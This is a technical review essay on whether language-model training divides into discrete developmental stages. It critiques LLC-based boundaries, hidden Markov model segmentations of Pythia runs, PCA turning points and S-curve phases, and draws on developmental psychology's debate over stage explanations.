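A rough calculation shows how this could affect the boundaries. Suppose the loss has a slope g along some direction but no curvature. The random walk used for the estimate then drifts downhill until the pull back toward the checkpoint balances the slope. The average loss along the walk is lower than at the start, which changes the estimate by

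−(nβ · g)² / γ

With the language model's settings (nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100), a loss slope of 0.58 lowers the LLC estimate by about 1.6, as much as the estimate falls over the whole of LM3. A change in slope could therefore create a peak or trough in the estimate even if the degeneracy stayed the same. Researchers could check this by reporting the size of the slope next to each estimate.

The curvature statistics that missed three of the regression model's four boundaries also had turning points. Curvature rose with the LLC early in LR2, began to fall around step 20,000 while the LLC was still rising, and turned upward again around step 120,000. Segmenting the run by curvature would therefore have put a boundary in the middle of LR2, where the LLC curve has none. The later turn is close to the boundary between LR3 and LR4, one of the weaker boundaries in the table, and gives it some support.

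### How a steady drift becomes a chain of states

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, developed the method that researchers later used to find five states in Pythia models. At each checkpoint, they calculate 14 statistics of the parameters, such as the average size of the weights, and rescale each one to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then fit a hidden Markov model (HMM) with K states, each with its own typical values of the statistics and some scatter around them. Fitting adjusts these values, and the probabilities of moving between states, to make the measurements as probable as possible. Finally, they label each checkpoint with one of the states.

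The researchers chose an HMM, which has discrete states, because earlier studies had suggested that learning can go through a few distinct states. The model therefore assumes discreteness and cannot test it. Each state in a standard HMM can represent only scatter around an average, not a steady rise, so the model can split a smooth drift into a chain of states.

Hu and colleagues choose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), calculated on a fifth of the runs that they keep out of the fitting. BIC rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. For a single measurement with normally distributed noise, it is

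BIC = n · ln(leftover variance) + (number of parameters) · ln n

where n is the number of checkpoints and lower is better.

This penalty does not prevent a method from finding stages in a straight line. Suppose a measurement rises steadily over 154 checkpoints, with noise whose standard deviation is 12% of the total rise. A staircase with K steps, which is a simplified HMM, needs 2K parameters (K levels, K − 1 boundaries and the size of the noise). The leftover variance is 0.0144 + 1/(12K²), and BIC is lowest at K = 5. If the noise is 5%, the lowest BIC is at K = 9. A researcher with cleaner measurements of the same line would therefore report more stages.

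Elgaar and Amiri tried every number of states from 1 to 20 in their study of Pythia models. BIC and AIC, a similar criterion with a smaller penalty, were both lowest at five. This agreement slightly supports their five states, because AIC would be lowest at seven for the straight line with 12% noise. But the comparison is loose, since they had 14 measurements and each state needed many more parameters. Also, none of the 20 models fairly represented the continuous view. An HMM with one state assumes that the measurements vary around a fixed average throughout training, which rules out any underlying change.

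Van der Wal and colleagues used five states for every model size because this made the sizes comparable and was close to the best number by BIC. These are the average durations of the states, in thousands of steps, calculated from when their models changed state.

| Parameters | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 | 33 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| 31 million | 7 | 35 | 27 | 35 | 39 |
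| 70 million | 6 | 22 | 30 | 36 | 49 |
| 160 million | 2 | 16 | 43 | 39 | 43 |
| 410 million | 18 | 17 | 38 | 41 | 29 |

After the first state, the smallest model's run divides into four nearly equal parts. Exactly equal parts between steps 5,000 and 143,000 would have boundaries at 39,500, 74,000 and 108,500. The reported boundaries are at 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000, and all three differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. One would expect this if the parameters changed quickly at first and then drifted steadily. In the 70-million-parameter model, each state lasts longer than the one before, as it would if the drift gradually slowed. Simple drift fits the two largest models less well.

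The sizes of the changes support a similar conclusion. For the 410-million-parameter model, van der Wal and colleagues list the statistics that mattered most in a few of the transitions. In the move from state 2 to state 3, which all the stable runs made, these statistics changed by 0.42 to 0.50 standard deviations. That is no larger than a steady drift would produce, since a straight line rescaled in the same way and cut into five equal parts has neighbouring averages that differ by 0.69. In the two runs that failed, the changes were much larger, from 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations, so the HMM seems to have detected real jumps there.

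Van der Wal and colleagues relate the states to an initial learning phase, from about step 1,000 to 10,000, and a critical phase, from about 10,000 to 100,000. In one place they put the two middle transitions before step 10,000, but their figures put them between 18,000 and 73,000. The HMM was poorly suited to detecting early changes because it gives every checkpoint equal weight and only 11 of the 154 come before step 1,000.

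Among real networks, the image classifiers that Hu and colleagues studied come closest to a null case. They trained one design 40 times on a standard set of photographs and found that training was smooth and barely depended on the random seed. The HMM still divided training into a chain of states, which every run followed. The overall size of the weights increased at every transition, and the transitions resembled one another.

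Hu and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the modular addition experiment with 40 seeds. Some runs went straight from the initial state to the state in which the network generalised, while others went through one or two more states and took longer. A single shared drift would not produce such forks, so they are better evidence that runs differ in kind. But the paths differed mainly in how far the overall size of the weights fell after memorisation (0.59, 1.68 or 2.08 standard deviations). These could be three groups of runs or a continuous range that the HMM divided into three. Adding a normalisation layer and using smaller batches made the network learn about 30 times faster, and the forks disappeared. The remaining chain still had one state for memorisation and another for generalisation, so a chain can contain real changes, but the HMM alone doesn't show which transitions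 they are.

Hu and colleagues suggest a better model for future work, the autoregressive HMM, in which each value depends on the previous one as well as on the current state. Measurements that changed along a straight line would therefore need only one state, and a new state would mean that they had started to change in a different way.

### Turning points in a random walk

Another way to segment a run is to draw the network's path through training and look for bends. The path has too many dimensions to draw, so researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions that account for most of the variation.

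Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that this can produce regular curves from pure chance. They considered a long random walk in a space with very many dimensions, where each step goes in a random direction. For a walk of length T, the position along the k-th principal component is approximately proportional to

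cos(πkt / T)

and this component accounts for a share of the variation equal to 6/(π²k²). The first three components account for 61%, 15% and 7%. The second turns around halfway through the walk, and the third turns around after one third and two thirds. Plotting the first against the second gives a parabola with its tip at the halfway point. A researcher might take the tip for a milestone, but the walk does nothing different there.

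This matters for "essential dynamics", a method that Hoogland and colleagues used alongside the LLC in the first version of their study, from early 2024. They applied PCA to the model's outputs at successive checkpoints and treated certain turning points in the resulting curve as milestones. The published version leaves this method out and cites Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on the difficulty of studying loss landscapes with such tools. The turning points may still have been meaningful, because outputs need not behave like a random walk, but they should count as milestones only if they differ from those a random walk would produce with the same checkpoints.

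Hoogland and colleagues make a comparison of this kind in the published version, but for a different purpose. When they applied PCA to the language model's positional embeddings, they saw the regular curves typical of a random walk. But the first component accounted for 94.2% of the variation at step 6,400, far above the 61% expected by chance. They concluded that the embeddings lie roughly along a line, possibly a curved one.

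Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also examined the training of two image classifiers, including the large network ResNet-50. The variation was spread across the components much as it is in a random walk with drift, which adds random steps to a steady movement in one direction. A random walk with drift is therefore a reasonable no-stage model for a network's parameters.

### Three phases in any S-shaped curve

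*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that language models give to correct and incorrect forms of words. After "I love", for example, a model should give "books" a higher probability than "book". The paper tested six sizes of Pythia at 27 checkpoints each and found three phases. The probabilities stayed level until a first turning point, before 100 million tokens of training, then rose until a second, between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, and then levelled off. By the end, the correct forms were about 30 to 35 times as probable as the incorrect ones.

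Any S-shaped curve has these three phases. A standard S-curve accelerates most at 21% of its rise and decelerates most at 79%, so a researcher can always mark two turning points and name the periods around them. The names "initialization", "accelerated learning" and "maturity plateau" describe the shape of the curve and would also fit a learner that improves smoothly.

The logarithmic axis can even create the S-shape. Suppose the probability of the correct form rises fastest at the start and slows as it approaches its final value, as in the shallow network described earlier. With a time constant of 1 billion tokens, it covers 1% of the distance in the first 10 million tokens, 10% in 100 million, 63% in 1 billion and 95% in 3 billion. On a logarithmic axis, this looks like a long wait, a rapid rise and a plateau, although there was no wait. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also plot the probabilities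 themselves on a logarithmic scale. Such a curve would still look flat at first if it started slightly above zero, because early gains would be small compared with the starting value.

The researchers say that OLMo3, a newer open model, appears to go through the same three phases. But they are assuming the first phase, because OLMo3's developers have not released checkpoints from around the first turning point.

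Their other results are evidence against treating the phases as stages of the whole network. They measured how similar each word's embedding was to its final value and again found three phases, but much later. In the Pythia models, the embeddings began to settle well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. At 20 billion tokens, a model would be in the last phase for word forms but the middle phase for embeddings.

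### Changes that fall between two checkpoints

A change can look sudden only because nobody saved the network while it was happening. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* follows Pythia-1.4B over 19 checkpoints. At each layer, the researchers measured how far a document's internal representation was from those of other documents and how many directions its tokens varied in, then plotted the two against each other. In eight fully trained models, the later layers fell in one central region of the plot, which the researchers call the working phase.

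Between steps 256 and 512, the share of Pythia-1.4B's later-layer points in this region jumped from almost zero to a large majority. The inertia coefficient fell to nearly zero in the same interval. It measures how much a document's movement across the map from one layer to the next continues its previous movement. The researchers interpret the change as a phase transition.

Pythia's developers released no checkpoint between these two steps, so the ratio of the transition's duration to the time at its end could be from almost 0 to 0.5. A third quantity, the rate at which neighbouring paths on the map draw together, was about zero before the transition and positive after it, with no such jump. The researchers had to combine checkpoints to estimate this rate, which could have made a jump harder to see.

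The share of points in a region can also make a smooth movement look more abrupt than it is. Suppose the points form a cloud with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its centre moves steadily from 0.2 outside the border to 0.2 inside it. The share inside rises from 2% to 98%, and more than two thirds of that rise comes in the middle half of the movement. Since the researchers drew the region around the places where trained models end up, we would also expect a model to enter it at some point during training. The untrained network was already inside the region at step 0, but the researchers assigned it to the other phase because of its inertia coefficient.

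Developmental psychologists have the same problem with infants. *The kleineWeltentdecker App*, which describes a smartphone diary of children's development, quotes a complaint by Karen Adolph and colleagues that testing children of different ages had produced "a gallery of before and after snapshots". In 2008, Adolph and colleagues tested how much the gaps between observations matter by deleting days from daily records of 32 motor skills in infants. Skills that had come and gone for a while in the full records then appeared to arrive in a single step, and the estimated starting ages became less accurate. Intervals longer than a week distorted the pattern severely.

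Researchers can do the same with a network. They could save a small model every ten steps and apply a segmentation method, then apply it again to only the checkpoints nearest steps 128, 256, 512 and so on. Any boundary that appears only in the thinned data comes from the spacing of the checkpoints.

### What a fair test would look like

A test of a segmentation method should start with artificial training runs that have no stages. A researcher could generate thousands of them from a smooth model of each measurement, such as a random walk with drift whose speed follows the learning rate. The artificial runs should have the same checkpoints and the same kind of noise as the real ones. The researcher then applies the full segmentation procedure to each run, including the choice of the number of stages. If the method finds as many boundaries in the artificial runs as in the real ones, and they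 are equally sharp, the boundaries in the real runs are not evidence of stages.

It is hard to decide how smooth the surrogates should be. A surrogate that can bend as often as the real curve will reproduce every plateau, while a straight line is too weak a comparison. It is best to choose the type of curve before looking at the boundaries, and to report results for more than one type.

Hu and colleagues' held-out runs guard against fitting the quirks of particular seeds, but a steady drift would occur in every seed, so an HMM would divide the held-out runs in much the same way. Held-out seeds can provide a stricter test if the prediction is more specific. One could locate the boundaries in half of the seeds, then measure how fast the other half change around those steps. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, one boundary is near step 72,000 and the middle of the next state is near step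 90,000. If the parameters drift steadily, they should change about as much in the 5,000 steps around the boundary as in the 5,000 steps around the middle of the state, but if the states are real, they should change much more around the boundary.

Different methods should also put boundaries in the same places. The Pythia models allow a rough comparison, although the studies used different sizes.

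| What the researchers measured | Proposed boundaries (steps) |
|---|---|
| Similarity of predictions between seeds (Fehlauer and colleagues) | 16; 256; 2,000 |
| Probabilities of word forms (Shirin Abkenar and colleagues) | Before about 50; between about 500 and 5,000 |
| Representations in later layers (*A phase diagram*) | Between 256 and 512 |
| Statistics of the parameters, smallest model (van der Wal and colleagues) | 5,000; 38,000; 72,000; 108,000 |

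Two of the studies point to a change soon after step 256, when Fehlauer and colleagues think the models start to use context. This agreement is encouraging, but that part of training has so few checkpoints that boundaries can easily coincide by chance. The HMM's boundaries all come later, so they do not confirm any of the others.

Finally, a segmentation method must be able to select a model without stages. The table below compares a five-step staircase with a straight line, using the BIC formula, for one measurement at 154 checkpoints.

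| What really happens | Noise, as a share of the total rise | Better model | Difference in BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 12% | Straight line | 67 |
| Steady rise | 5% | Straight line | 166 |
| Five equal steps | 12% | Straight line | 4 |
| Five equal steps | 5% | Staircase | 92 |

In the first row, a researcher who compared only staircases would have chosen five stages, although the straight line is far better. The third row shows the opposite error. With 12% noise, the straight line is slightly better even though the five steps are real, because it needs fewer parameters. Researchers should therefore also create surrogate runs with real steps and check that the test can detect them. If it can't, a better result for the smooth model is little evidence that the network lacks stages.

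## Do stages explain anything beyond the measurements that define them?

A segmentation could pass all of these tests and still only describe a training run. Suppose the LLC curve levels off near step 8,500 in every seed, and no smooth surrogate reproduces this. Even then, saying that a model continues repeated patterns because it has entered stage LM4 might just restate that it has started to continue them.

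### Metaphor, description and explanation

Brainerd distinguished three ways in which psychologists use the word "stage". Some use it as a metaphor, and their stages need not correspond to anything measurable. The usual example is Erik Erikson's theory of development. Far more often, psychologists use stages to describe how a behaviour changes with age, dividing the change into a few periods. Brainerd considered these divisions typically arbitrary, because different sets of stages can describe the same change equally well.

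A theory's stages explain behaviour only if the theory describes behaviours that change with age, proposes causes for the changes, and provides a way to measure those causes separately from the behaviours. Suppose a mother asks why her one-year-old sucks his thumb, and someone replies that he is in the oral stage. Psychoanalytic theory proposes causes but provides no way to detect them apart from behaviour such as thumb-sucking, so Brainerd concluded that the person replying has only repeated that the child sucks his thumb.

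His contrasting example was G. E. Coghill's work on salamander embryos. Coghill divided the development of their movement into five stages, from muscular contraction to swimming, and described the changes in the nervous system that went with them. Saying that an embryo is in the flexure stage does explain why it contracts when its skin is lightly touched, because a researcher can examine the nervous system without watching the embryo move.

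Brainerd placed Piaget's stages between description and explanation. Piaget had discussed general causes of cognitive growth, but had not tied particular causes to particular stages or said how to measure them. Even so, psychologists used the stages as explanations. When only some children learned conservation from training, psychologists said that those children had reached the concrete operational stage.

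### Replies to Brainerd

Several commentators thought this test was too strict. Robert Ennis pointed out that scientists used atoms, molecules and genes in explanations before they could measure them independently. He added that even a weak explanation can be informative. If an employee asks why the boss was harsh, and a colleague says the boss is in a grumpy mood, the answer suggests that the employee did nothing wrong, even if the harsh remarks are the only evidence of the mood.

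A stage label for a network can be informative in the same way. If a model completes "Ada" with "Lovelace" because it has reached the induction stage, it would also complete an invented name that appeared earlier in the passage. A model that had only memorised "Ada Lovelace" would not.

Tracy Kendler argued that stages also allow predictions. Placing a child in the second of three stages implies that the child has been through the first and will reach the third, and either claim could be wrong. Kurt Fischer held that a theory would explain development if it consistently predicted new sequences and synchronies, and that Piaget's theory failed because its predictions were often wrong. He also warned that a correlation between two things that change with age is poor evidence of synchrony; in one of his samples, the correlation between classification skill and shoe size was 0.88.

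Flavell thought that Brainerd had confused explaining a stage with using the stage to explain behaviour. A way of thinking could explain a child's answers even if nobody knew how the child had acquired it. This is probably the best reply to Brainerd, but it requires evidence that the stage covers more than the behaviour in question. Berndt similarly argued that using a stage to explain a particular behaviour can fairly be called circular unless there is evidence that the stage describes the child's thinking in general.

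Two commentators looked for an independent measure in the brain and reached opposite conclusions. Herman Epstein reported spurts of brain growth at ages close to those of Piaget's stages. Kathleen Gibson replied, in effect, that the cortex matures gradually, with no sudden change in its tissue after infancy. So an independent measurement does not settle the question if different measurements of the same system disagree, as the LLC and curvature did for the regression model.

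John and Janice Baldwin doubted that stages would remain useful once researchers knew what caused the development. Infant monkeys progress from clinging to their mothers to exploring and then to social play. The Baldwins attributed this progression to a gradual rise in the amount of stimulation the infants find rewarding. This cause also explains why monkeys in bare laboratory cages progress more slowly, which the stage names do not.

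### Is the LLC a cause?

Like Coghill, people who study networks can look inside the learner. They can identify a previous-token head from its attention pattern without testing whether the model copies names. They have also intervened by supplying parts of the induction circuit or suppressing attention between grammatically related words. These experiments meet Brainerd's requirement, but each identifies causes of a single skill. If induction heads explain why a model copies, saying that the model is in stage LM4 adds nothing unless the stage also explains other changes.

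The LLC is a better candidate for a general cause because it describes the whole network. It also measures more than current performance, since two networks with the same loss can have different LLCs. But Hoogland and colleagues use the LLC curve to place the boundaries between stages, so a stage cannot explain why the curve changes direction there. To explain the changes in behaviour, they would have to show that degeneracy affects development, and they leave that to future work.

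In the small autoencoder, the LLC helped explain the Bayesian learner's switch from the pentagon to the hexagon because Chen and colleagues could calculate the loss and the LLC of both solutions. For a language model, researchers can estimate the LLC of the current network, but they do not know the loss or the LLC of the solution it will reach next.

Researchers could test for a causal effect by making two copies of a network that give the same outputs but have different LLCs. They could do this with the unneeded unit described earlier, because zeroing its incoming weight gives a different LLC from zeroing its outgoing weights. They could then train both copies on the same data and see whether later skills appear at different times. As a control, they would also need to alter other copies by a similar amount without changing the outputs or the LLC, because any change to the parameters may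 affect later training.

### When the same data have a different effect

A stage boundary would explain something beyond the curve used to place it if the same training example helped the network on one side of the boundary and harmed it on the other. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* predicts such changes because two examples can be related differently in the network's solutions before and after the boundary.

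Suppose the losses on two examples have a covariance of 0.02 under the old solution, so training on one helps with the other. Under the new solution the covariance is −0.01, so training on one harms the other. Halfway through the switch, the two covariances average 0.005. If the new solution also lowers the two losses by 0.4 and 0.3, the split between solutions adds 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.03. The total covariance is then 0.035, which is higher than under either solution alone.

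The experiments on the small linear network fit this pattern. The researchers left the dog out of training entirely, and also tried removing it for only 100 epochs at different points in training. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier. These times matched the peaks in the influence curves.

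However, influence can change sign without any switch between solutions. Suppose a network cannot yet tell a dog from a sparrow. For both animals, it predicts a for "can move" and a/2 for "has fur", where the correct answers are 1 and 1 for the dog, and 1 and 0 for the sparrow. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, a small increase in a lowers the two losses at these rates:

dog: 1.5 − 1.25a

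sparrow: 1 − 1.25a

Training on the dog raises a throughout the range from 0 to 1. This helps with the sparrow until a reaches 0.8 and harms it afterwards, even though a changes smoothly. The linear network in the experiments also follows smooth equations, and the researchers derived the changing influence of training examples from them. Their results show that an example's effect depends on the state of the network, but that state could be a continuous quantity rather than a stage.

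In Pythia-14M, opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon began to interfere with each other. More direct evidence comes from the experiment on repeated patterns. The researchers trained a 3-million-parameter model several times with the same seed, each time quadrupling the weight of these patterns during a different 500-step window.

Without extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed them or prevented them from forming properly. Extra weight from step 2,000 to 2,500 had little effect on when they formed, and in later windows it made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. The influence curve from the unmodified run indicated which windows would help.

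This is good evidence that timing matters, but not that the LLC boundaries do. The researchers identified the favourable period from the influence curve. In Hoogland and colleagues' model of about the same size, stage LM2 lasted from step 900 to step 6,500. If the boundaries were similar here, every window from step 1,000 onward fell within LM2, yet the same extra data slowed learning in one part of the stage and sped it up in another. The two models may have developed at different speeds, so checking this would require calculating the LLC and influence curves for the same run.

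A direct test would apply the extra weight in windows just before and just after an LLC boundary, and in two windows the same distance apart inside one stage. If the boundary marks a real change, the effect of the extra weight should differ more across the boundary than within the stage.

### The proposed phases of Pythia

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, examined which texts move a model toward its final parameters. If θ is the model's current position, θ* its final position and Δ an update, then

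contribution = ‖θ* − θ‖² − ‖θ* − θ − Δ‖²

This is how much the update reduces the squared distance to the end point. They divided each update among its training examples and estimated the contributions from saved checkpoints of 18 Pythia runs.

Nishida and colleagues report that difficult texts, and texts about science and computing, contributed less in van der Wal and colleagues' initial learning phase (up to about step 10,000) than in the critical phase that followed (up to about step 100,000). In Pythia-1.4B, the most difficult fifth of the texts supplied about 20% of the normalised contribution early in training and about 25% in the middle. Texts about science and computing were common among the lowest contributors in the first half of training, and literature became more common among the lowest contributors later.

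The results fit the proposed phases only loosely. The average contribution peaked around step 40,000. The share of examples that moved the model away from its end point began to rise markedly after about step 70,000 and reached 8–10% near the end. Both changes happened well inside the critical phase. The plotted curves also average over ten checkpoint intervals, or about 10,000 steps for most of the run, so they could not show a sharp change at step 10,000.

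Model size is a further difficulty. Van der Wal and colleagues reported the same phases for all their models. But in the two smallest models that Nishida and colleagues studied, science and computing became more common among the lowest contributors toward the end of training, the opposite of the trend in larger models. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may go through similar phases more slowly. If so, the phases need a definition that does not rely on fixed step numbers.

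Some of the change in contribution would occur without phases. If a model moves toward its end point in ten equal steps along a straight line, the first step reduces the squared distance from 100 to 81 and the last reduces it from 1 to 0, so the contributions fall from 19 to 1 even though the steps are equal. This could explain part of the late decline, but not the earlier rise.

The scores also depend on the choice of end point. When Nishida and colleagues measured progress toward the checkpoint at step 30,000, the scores had an average rank correlation of −0.55 with the original ones. The negative correlation is less surprising given that four of the five intervals they tested came after step 30,000, so moving toward that checkpoint meant going backwards. More importantly, the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently when they measured influence on the loss for particular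 kinds of text. The shift was broadly similar across ordinary seeds, but it may reflect the path to one set of parameters more than a general change in what the model can learn.

### Predicting a transition in advance

Kendler's reply suggests a more practical test. If knowing a network's stage helps predict what it will learn next and when, the stage is useful even if nobody knows its cause. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition.

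The fall in the LLC during LM3 is an unreliable sign that induction heads are about to form. The LLC also fell early in the training of the one-layer model, which cannot form the two-layer induction circuit, and some runs of the two-layer model had no such fall. Predicting induction heads from this signal would have produced a false alarm for the one-layer model and could have missed the transition in those two-layer runs.

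Forecasts of single skills have worked better. Examples are Nam and colleagues' predictions for parity tasks and the copying test in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, neither of which required dividing the whole training run into stages.

It is less clear whether influence gives an early warning. *Influence Dynamics* trained another copy of Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps. The induction heads' scores began to rise just before the influence between repeated tokens jumped, so the scores would have given at least as much warning. In the experiment with extra weight, influence began to change faster at around step 2,000, about 5,000 steps before the heads formed. That could be a useful warning, but the runs shared a seed, so they do not show whether the interval would be the same with other seeds.

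A signal that always comes first may still be useless for predicting the time of a transition.

| Run | Early signal | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| A | Step 3,800 | Step 7,400 |
| B | Step 4,000 | Step 7,000 |
| C | Step 4,200 | Step 6,600 |

In these invented runs, the signal comes before every transition, but predicting that each transition comes 3,000 steps after its signal (the average delay) gives errors of 600, 0 and 600 steps. Ignoring the signal and always predicting step 7,000 gives smaller errors of 400, 0 and 400 steps. A real forecast should therefore be more accurate than one based on the average timing from other seeds.

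A test of whether stages add explanatory power should use only the checkpoints available when each forecast is made. Hoogland and colleagues smooth the whole LLC curve before looking for plateaus, so later measurements can affect where they place an earlier boundary. Researchers could instead make two forecasts at each checkpoint, one from the loss, the LLC and the step number so far, and another that also includes the current stage. If the second is no more accurate on new seeds, the stage is only a description in Brainerd's sense, at least for the transition being forecast.
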